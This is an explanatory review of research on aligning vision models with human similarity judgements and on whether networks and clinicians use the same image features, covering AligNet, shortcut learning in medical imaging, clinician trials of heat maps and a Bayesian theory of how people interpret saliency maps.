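Random guessing would match people's choice a third of the time. The upper limit, called the noise ceiling, is harder to determine because people disagree with one another. The usual estimate leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person's answer matches the majority of the others. Suppose four out of five people pick the starfish and one picks the cat. Each of the four matches the majority of the others, and the fifth does not, so agreement on these three pictures is 80%. The noise ceiling is the average agreement over all the sets of three.

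### Training models towards human judgements

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* tests whether training can bring models' similarity judgements closer to people's. The largest collection of human judgements, THINGS, contains 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people, but they cover only 1,854 pictures, one per object. Lampinen and Greff, who worked on the project, explain that a powerful model trained directly on so few pictures soon fits them too closely and loses many of its earlier skills. The researchers therefore developed AligNet, a method with three steps.

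The first step makes a teacher. The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on pictures and text, and left its parameters unchanged. They added a single adjustable layer that turns each list of numbers x into a new list,

x′ = Wx + b

where the matrix W stretches and mixes the values and b shifts them. They fitted W and b so that the new lists predicted people's choices in THINGS. Each set of three pictures usually had only one person's answer, so a statistical model first estimated how a larger group would have divided. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling, so that pictures the original model treated as close neighbours would remain neighbours. The teacher's agreement with human answers rose from 44% to 62%, against a noise ceiling of 67%.

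In the second step, the teacher generated new judgements. The researchers used its representations to sort more than a million ImageNet pictures into clusters, then drew ten million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, they recorded the probability that the teacher gave to each of the three possible choices.

The third step trained other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. With p for the teacher's probability of each choice and q for the student's, the loss is

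loss = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 80% and the fox and cat 10% each, while the student has the probabilities in the table. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.24) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.67) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.09), or about 0.78. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training could change all of the student's parameters, but a second penalty discouraged large changes from their starting values.

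### What the training changed

To test the students, the researchers collected new human judgements in a dataset called Levels. 473 people judged sets of three ImageNet photographs, with five people judging each set. Some sets show three broadly different things, some show three examples of one category, and some show two examples of one category and one of another.

| | Broadly different things | One category | Two of one category, one of another |
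|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models before training | 35–57% | 41–63% | 70–94% |
| The same models after training | 66–69% | 59–63% | 93–94% |
| Agreement among people | 62% | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |

(The paper's main text gives 36% as the lowest starting score for broad categories, but its detailed results include a model at 35%.)

Before further training, most models could already tell which two pictures belonged to the same category, but they were weak at relating different categories to one another, and some were barely above chance. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After further training, it placed them near other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model since overtaken by newer ones, did better on broad categories than any of the seven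 models before their further training, but worse than all of them afterwards.

The trained models scored above the noise ceiling on broad categories, but that does not make their judgements more human than people's. The ceiling compares one person with the majority of the others, while the model's score compares the model with the majority of the whole group. If four of five people pick the starfish, a model that picks it scores 100% on that set, while agreement among people is 80%. A model trained on averaged judgements can also avoid the unusual opinions that individual people sometimes have. The best trained model still differed from the majority on 31% of the broad-category sets, although a majority of five people is a noisy guide to what most people would choose.

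Only part of the improvement came from human judgements. In a control experiment, students learned from a teacher that the researchers had not fitted to people's choices. On broad categories, ViT-B rose from 36% to 56% in the control and to 68% with the full method, so copying a strong model accounted for about 20 of its 32 percentage points. For DINOv2, the control lowered the score from 57% to 49%, while the full method raised it to 69%. In cases where an AligNet model and a control model disagreed, every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often.

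Training also made the models' uncertainty more human-like. People take longer to answer when a choice is difficult. The correlation between their response times and the models' uncertainty about broad categories rose from almost zero before training to between about 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards.

### Effects on accuracy and robustness

The trained models also got better at tasks that didn't involve judging similarity. In one test, a simple classifier had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, using a model's representations. The researchers tried four models on ten collections of pictures, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. In one of the largest gains, DINOv2's accuracy on a collection of pet photographs rose to 2.7 times its original level.

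Another set of tests changed the kinds of examples within a category between training and testing. For instance, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. Every model improved on all four datasets of this type. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These gains make sense if a representation that groups lizards with other animals helps a classifier generalise from one animal to another. But these comparisons are between each model and its original version, so on their own they do not separate the effect of human judgements from that of copying a strong teacher. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of the field, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that closer agreement with human representations does not always bring better performance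 or more human-like behaviour.

### Similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each picture one fixed list of numbers, so the similarity between any two pictures never changes. People's judgements of similarity can depend on what other pictures they see. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) use the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart could go with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because both pictures include an animal. When people also saw a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe as the odd one out.

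Born and colleagues built a model in which the context picture changes how much each feature counts. Suppose each picture's list has just two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). If both features count equally, the cart has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the context picture is a deer and it doubles the weight of "animal", the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.2, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. The real model learned such weightings for lists of 768 numbers.

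Adding context improved the predictions even for models already trained with AligNet. The AligNet version of DINOv2 matched 57.7% of people's choices. Refitting it to the new task without context raised this to 59.8%, and adding context raised it to 68.7%. The AligNet versions of SigLIP and ViT improved by similar amounts.

The size of the effect is less certain because of how the researchers built the task. The original participants saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to the central picture. Born and colleagues turned these choices into an odd-one-out task, which the participants never did themselves. They combined the two chosen pictures with one the participant had not chosen, used the central picture as the context, and counted the unchosen picture as the odd one out. A model could therefore do well by rejecting whichever picture was least like the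 context, without judging how similar the other two were to each other. The results show that context helps to predict these choices, but they may overstate how much context changes similarity judgements in general.

### Human-like judgements without human judgements

Models can also learn to judge similarity more like people do without training on human similarity judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks on ImageNet photographs but replaced the usual 1,000 categories with as few as eight. To make these labels, they found the main directions in which an existing model's representations varied and split the pictures at the median along each one. Each split doubles the number of classes, so three splits give eight.

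Networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched the similarity structure in THINGS better than networks trained on the same photographs with 1,000 categories. They also did better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including versions of CLIP and DINO. The eight-class network was closer to people than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the objects. Another network with coarse labels was trained on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, and did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

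The type of coarse label mattered. Classes based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect features such as brightness and contrast, worked poorly. Eight classes based on whether something is natural or artificial, small or large, and usually indoors or outdoors worked better than 1,000 categories, though slightly less well than the classes derived from CLIP.

The THINGS test drew its pictures at random from 1,854 different objects, which probably helps explain the result. Three random objects will usually differ in broad ways, so a network that separates animals from food and vehicles will do well even if it is poor at telling similar animals apart. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that human vision also supports much finer distinctions, which eight classes cannot teach. The models in their comparison had not trained on human similarity judgements, so the result does not show that coarse labels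 work better than AligNet. The labels also drew on human knowledge, since CLIP learned from text and the researchers chose the other eight classes by hand.

In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn new tasks quickly from a few examples. They used thousands of tasks based on concepts such as "small animals" or "fabric items", which they extracted automatically from CLIP, and used no human judgements. When they applied this training to the representations of four existing models, it improved predictions of people's choices in THINGS for all four, and in Levels in eleven of twelve comparisons. A model trained on the same tasks without having to work out each new one from examples usually predicted people's choices less well.

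Three kinds of training can make a model's similarity judgements more human-like: training on human judgements, training on a few broad labels and training to learn quickly. At most one of these can closely resemble how people learned to judge similarity, and a high score on THINGS does not show which.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often compare models of human vision by fitting a matrix W to each one, as in AligNet's first step, and checking which fitted model best predicts people's choices. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested whether this procedure identifies the correct model in cases where the correct model is already known.

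They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS judgements. They then used one fitted model to simulate human answers, with about as much random variation as real people's answers. Next, they returned all 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers, to their original representations and fitted a new W for each to the simulated data. If the procedure works, the model that produced the answers should predict them best.

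With a few thousand simulated answers, the model that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 answers, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, and a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 often ranked first when another model had produced the data.

The matrix W causes much of the problem because it can reshape very different representations until they predict nearly the same choices. When Avitan and Golan constrained W more, the right model became easier to identify, but all the models predicted real people's choices less accurately. A researcher who picks the method with the best predictions will therefore tend to pick the one that is worst at telling models apart. Identifying the right model is even harder in real experiments, because the answers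 come from human vision, which is not one of the candidates.

This criticism applies to some of these studies more than others. Mehta and Bonner compared representations without fitting them to human data, so a flexible W cannot explain their result. AligNet's students were tested on Levels without a new matrix, but training had already made them all more like the same teacher. Seven models that had scored between 35% and 57% on broad categories ended up within three percentage points of one another. Their scores are good evidence that they now predict people's choices, but little evidence that any one of them works more like human vision than the others.

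### Why similar behaviour does not prove similar features

Suppose the three pictures show a horse in a field, a zebra on grassland and a lorry on a road. A person may pick the lorry as the odd one out because the other two are animals, and a model may pick it because the other two have green backgrounds. They will keep agreeing as long as animals appear on grass. They can also make the same mistake for different reasons. If a horse is small and far away, a person may miss it because its outline is unclear, and a network may miss it because too little of its coat is visible. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar for convolutional networks when images are moderately distorted, since shape and texture both partly survive and different strategies can lead to the same answers.

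There is also a mathematical reason why similarity judgements cannot identify the features inside a model. Let X be a table with one picture's list of numbers in each row, so that XXᵀ contains the similarity of every pair. If Q rotates all the lists in the same way, then

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Rotating a model's lists of numbers can change every number in them without changing the similarities between the lists. Two models could therefore make identical odd-one-out choices even if no single number in one had a counterpart in the other.

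Even when a model and people make the same choices, researchers therefore have to alter the pictures, for example by removing one cue at a time, to find out whether both rely on the same features. Putting the horse on a road and the lorry in a field would distinguish between the two explanations above.

### Whether human-like models are easier to explain

Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like mistakes would be more predictable and interpretable, but they did not test this on people. The AligNet researchers trained models to group things more as people do, but did not test whether this made explanations of the models easier to understand.

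*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It measured how well people understood the internal features of six vision transformers. People understood the features better in models whose representations matched human judgements about broad categories, but not in models that more closely matched human judgements about fine distinctions. This is a correlation across only six models, and some other difference between them could explain it.

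It also fits poorly with the Levels results. People found the features of a ViT-B trained on labels easier to understand than those of DINOv2, yet before AligNet training a ViT-B scored 36% on broad categories in Levels, against DINOv2's 57%. The studies may have used different versions of these models, and the link may depend on how researchers measure similarity to people. A stronger test would be to train a model towards human judgements, leave a matched copy unchanged, and compare how well people can predict each one's answers after seeing explanations.

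## Evidence from medical images and the clinicians who read them

Radiologists can usually give reasons for a diagnosis. They learn named signs of disease, most of which have a physiological explanation, so researchers can compare a network's features with those that experts have already described. A wrong reason can also do harm. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that a patient whom a program wrongly labels healthy may get no treatment. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) mentions a skin cancer classifier, approved in Europe as a medical device, that had learned to associate surgeons' markings on the skin with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

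### Mammograms without fine detail

Makino and colleagues tested whether radiologists and networks use the same features to find cancer in mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They removed fine detail with a low-pass filter. Any picture is a sum of waves, in which long waves carry gradual changes in brightness and short waves carry fine detail. The filter multiplies the strength of each wave by

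M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is how often the wave repeats per millimetre of breast and D₀ sets the severity. If D₀ is one repeat per millimetre, a wave 2 mm long keeps 88% of its strength, a 1 mm wave 61% and a 0.5 mm wave 14%. The study used nine levels, from no filtering to a setting of 4 mm.

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and decided whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at a random level of filtering, because an earlier look at the same breast could have influenced a later answer. Five networks read every exam at every level. To compare the two sets of answers, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which the probability of a "malignant" answer is

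p = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

In this formula, b stands for the type of lesion, μ for the particular breast, ν for the reader's habits and γ for the effect of the filter. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the other terms add up to zero, a γ of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a γ of −1 gives 27%. The researchers also measured how well the answers separated malignant breasts from the rest.

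They analysed two kinds of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, which radiologists often have to zoom in to see. Soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, are less localised. For microcalcifications, filtering made both the radiologists and the networks less confident and less accurate. This is inconclusive, because blurring the specks would hurt any reader who relies on them, whichever of their features that reader uses. For soft-tissue lesions, filtering had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks clearly worse.

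In a second experiment, seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. The researchers then filtered the marked regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image. For soft-tissue lesions, filtering outside the marked regions hurt the networks about as much as filtering the whole image, while filtering inside them hurt the networks less. Much of the fine detail that affected the networks was therefore outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

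However, the networks had trained only on sharp mammograms. When Makino and colleagues trained new ones on filtered mammograms, most of the effect on soft-tissue lesions disappeared, but the effect on microcalcifications largely remained. So networks can detect soft-tissue lesions without fine detail, and the first networks may have done worse partly because blurred images were unfamiliar. The radiologists had not trained on filtered images either, but they coped. The experiment is good evidence that fine detail influenced the networks and not the radiologists, but weaker evidence that it helped the networks find cancer. The experiment included only about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, although a second network design gave similar results.

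### How pooling two kinds of lesion hides the difference

Makino and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had analysed all the lesions together. The invented numbers below show how that can happen. They give the number of malignant lesions detected, out of 30 of each kind.

| | Radiologists, sharp | Radiologists, filtered | Network, sharp | Network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
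| Microcalcifications | 24 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Soft-tissue lesions | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Both kinds | 48 | 36 | 48 | 36 |

In the bottom row, filtering lowers detection from 80% to 60% for both the radiologists and the network. But the radiologists lose twelve microcalcifications and no soft-tissue lesions, while the network loses six of each. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Here it disappears because the radiologists lose more microcalcifications and the network loses more soft-tissue lesions, and these differences cancel out in the total.

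Choosing the subgroups takes medical knowledge and enough cases. Makino and colleagues had only four malignant breasts with architectural distortions (places where something pulls the tissue out of shape), so they combined these with masses and asymmetries. Combining them could have hidden a difference among the three in the same way.

### Predicting race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believe that race is almost impossible to identify from a scan, though the study did not test any radiologists.

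The researchers measured the networks' performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. On mammograms, they reached 0.81.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses alone predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks still scored about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Networks trained on images stripped of their broad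 structure also did well, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

Saliency maps did not help, because no region consistently mattered. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher.

The researchers doubted that differences in how hospitals take X-rays could explain the result, partly because two of their collections came from places that presumably imaged everyone in the same way. Later work casts doubt on that assumption. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites evidence that the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient, is a major contributor. The standard direction is from back to front, but when patients are too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bedside and take the picture from the front.

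*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) found that a race classifier responded to the height of the collarbones relative to the lungs, which differs between the two views. The balance of Black and White patients in the training data also differed between the views. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays from White and Asian patients, likewise attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race prediction from ultrasound videos of the heart was less accurate and transferred poorly between institutions. The way images are taken probably explains part of why models can predict race, but Lang and colleagues could not fully explain even the collarbone effect.

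### Whether diagnostic models use race

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to do so, but they relied on earlier reports of unequal performance and did not test the claim. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze its parameters, then trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal representation. The classifier's AUC was 0.64 at the original hospital and 0.62 at another, far below the scores of networks trained directly to predict race.

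Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the score at the second hospital to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, but made no difference at the first. Sutariya and Petersen call cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcuts. The benefit looks modest, since the gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups narrowed only from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital and did not narrow at the first.

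Two groups of patients can be treated unequally even when a model has the same AUC for both. Suppose a model gives every sick patient in one group a score of 0.8 and every healthy patient 0.3, while in another group the scores are 0.9 and 0.6. The model ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both AUCs are 1, but a shared threshold of 0.5 produces false alarms only in the second group.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found this kind of pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. At one hospital, no model had a significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 had a significant difference in false positive rates. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. When the researchers compared only X-rays from the same hospital with the same view and patients of similar age, 88 models still had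 a significant difference. View and age therefore do not fully explain the gap, but that does not prove that the models were detecting race.

### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on lettering

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers with similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore reveal the label. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

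Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each source. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a million-fold (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

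Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in patients' positions in their second collection, so a network could use position there too. Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

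### A randomised trial of heat maps

Clinicians have to interpret a heat map during a diagnosis, without the time DeGrave and colleagues had to study many maps and test their interpretations. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a biased model.

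The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They saw descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without a model and six with one. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

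Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have had no effect, and they probably did not recover most of the loss.

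Some maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in people over 80. To use such a map, a clinician had to notice that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, suspect that the model was using it to estimate age, and discount the prediction. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The maps pointed to the irrelevant feature, so the problem seems to lie more in interpreting the maps than in the maps themselves.

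Predictions can also be persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. A heat map that raises only mild doubts may not overcome that trust.

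### Newer studies with clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a model's prediction separately from the effect of its explanation. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation added. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of the model's training images. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

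Clinicians varied widely around the average. Some did worse with explanations than with the estimate alone, and neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Their confidence rose slightly after the explanations, but their trust in the model did not.

The researchers also measured appropriate reliance, which means relying on the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's own and not when it is worse. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With only ten clinicians, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

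Other studies are more favourable. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that heat maps raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9%. But the radiologists had already read the same scans without the maps, so the second look may have helped. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease with no help, then with a network's answer, and then with boxes around the patches that contributed most to the answer. This order separates the effect of the boxes from the effect of the answer, but some of the ophthalmologists co-wrote the paper.

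How much an explanation helps may depend on its type and on the reader's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with those based on typical examples. It also cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but did not significantly benefit experts.

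The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians can tell when an explanation helps them. In the fetal-age study, those who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates improved. But Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. Of the 33 physicians surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said heat maps boosted confidence by showing what the AI saw. But seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing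 Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, complained that the highlights were broad and generic, and none of them trusted the model.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians. Heat maps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts had more support, though the reviewers consider the evidence methodologically fragile.

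### Irrelevant cues and signs that clinicians do not know

When a network uses something that clinicians ignore, it may be relying on an irrelevant cue, such as lettering, or on a real sign of disease that medicine has not yet described. Clinicians should disregard an irrelevant cue but might want to learn a new sign. To investigate the difference, Lang and colleagues trained an image generator to reproduce medical images while preserving the features that affected a classifier. They then searched for generator settings that changed the classifier's output, and redrew images with one of these settings turned up or down. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers examined the results.

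Two of their findings concern photographs of the eye. One classifier was more likely to predict low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, when the generator added eyeliner. The panel suspected a confounder, because low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Another classifier was more likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar when the edge of the eyelid was paler. The panel thought this might be a real sign, since disease of the oil glands in the eyelids is more common in people with diabetes.

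A heat map for either classifier could highlight the edge of the eyelid, but it would not show whether the classifier was responding to make-up or to pale skin. For the soft-tissue lesions in mammograms, a map might likewise highlight tissue that radiologists had not found suspicious, but it could not show whether the fine detail there was an early sign of cancer or an accident of the training data. Maps worked better for the COVID-19 classifiers because the letters were compact and the researchers already knew that lettering is not a symptom.

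Generated images show what changed as well as where, but they cannot show whether a feature is a real sign of disease. Lang and colleagues found that a pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar. The ring is a real physical feature, but the panel expected it to raise the predicted chance, because blood sugar tends to rise with age. They suspected that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, which left healthier older people in the data.

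A technical cue can also carry medical information. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) notes that the choice of X-ray view is closely associated with the patient's condition. A bedside X-ray is therefore evidence that someone is ill, even though the view is not a sign of any particular disease. A classifier that relies on the view may do well until a hospital changes which patients get bedside X-rays.

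Researchers need new data to distinguish irrelevant cues from real signs. They could photograph patients without eyeliner and check whether the classifier still predicts low haemoglobin. For the pale eyelids, they could examine the oil glands directly and test whether the link with blood sugar holds in other groups of patients.

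## A theory of what people infer from an explanation

Heat maps did little to stop clinicians in the Michigan trial from following a biased model, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis. To predict when an explanation will change someone's mind, researchers need a theory of how people interpret it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed one for saliency maps in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*.

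According to the theory, people start by expecting the model to decide as they would, which psychologists call projection. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible answer. The more closely the two maps match for an answer, the more strongly they believe that the model gave that answer.

### The formula and a worked example

Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence. For a picture x, a saliency map e and a possible answer c, the reader's belief that the model answered c is

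P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ_c′ [ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x) ]

P(c | x) is the prior, the reader's belief before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits what the reader would have drawn to justify c. The sum runs over all possible answers, so the beliefs add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on the similarity s between the model's map and the reader's:

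p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − s))

Here λ is the decay rate, which sets how fast the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 that people generalise less and less from one thing to another, in roughly this way, as the two become less similar. With eᵢ and dᵢ for the strength of pixel i in the model's map and the reader's drawing,

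s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / ( √Σeᵢ² · √Σdᵢ² )

This is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they mark entirely different pixels.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, describe a photograph of a barn that a network labelled "flagpole". The saliency map gave more weight to the weather vane than to the building. Suppose a reader has to guess whether the network chose "barn" or "flagpole". The numbers below are invented and use a decay rate of 5.

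| | Barn | Flagpole |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before seeing the map | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity of the map to the reader's drawing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| exp(−5 · (1 − s)) | 0.018 | 0.368 |
| First row × third row | 0.013 | 0.110 |
| Belief after seeing the map | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The λ in front of the exponential is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The map has changed the reader's guess from a wrong answer to the right one.

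Now suppose the network answered "flagpole" because of the open sky around the roof, and the map faithfully marks the sky. Few people would mark sky to justify either answer. If the similarity to the flagpole drawing is 0.1 instead of 0.8 and nothing else changes, the reader's belief that the network answered "barn" rises to 0.79, even though the map is accurate.

A faithful map can also mislead when the network is right. If the network had answered "barn" because of the weather vane, the numbers in the table would be the same, and the reader would wrongly conclude that it had answered "flagpole". A map helps most when the network gives a surprising answer for a reason that a person would also give for that answer.

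With two possible answers, only the difference between the similarities matters. A map that resembles both drawings equally leaves the reader's belief at 0.70.

### How well the theory predicted people's answers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each photograph, people guessed which of two labels the network had assigned. One was the true label, and the other was the network's wrong label if it had misclassified the photograph, or otherwise a category it often confused with the true one.

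Forty-one people saw only the photographs and labels, and their average answers were used as the prior. Another 46 people also saw saliency maps. To make each map, the researchers hid parts of the photograph with 1,000 random masks, then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network confident in its answer. Two other groups drew the regions that mattered, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the false ones.

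The table shows how often people predicted the network's answer correctly.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| Network right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |
| All 89 photographs | 51% | 59% |

Even with maps, people predicted the network's errors less accurately than a coin toss would have. The overall gain also depends on how often the network is wrong, and it was wrong on two thirds of these photographs. If the same changes applied to a network that was right 90% of the time, maps would lower people's overall performance by about one percentage point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3).

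The three-point fall on correct answers is small enough to be chance. But Yang and colleagues found a clearer fall, from 85% to 79%, in their 2021 experiment, where people saw example pictures as well as maps. Performance on errors rose from 33% to 44%. Explanations seem to make people more willing to believe that the network has made a mistake, including when it has not.

For each photograph in the 2022 experiment, the theory predicted how many people would guess the network's answer correctly after seeing the map. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. Much of that correlation probably comes from the prior. People were much better at predicting the network's correct answers than its errors whether or not they saw maps, so the answers of the group without maps would also correlate with those of the group with maps.

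Comparing the theory with simplified versions of it is a better test of what the likelihood adds. The researchers set λ using 88 photographs, predicted the share of people who would choose each label for the remaining one, and repeated this with each photograph left out in turn. They scored each version by the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 60% when the actual share is 70% scores 0.01.

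| Simplified version | Extra squared error compared with the full theory | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only, with no use of the map | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| Maps compared by adding up the differences between pixels | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| Likelihood that does not rise steadily with similarity | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

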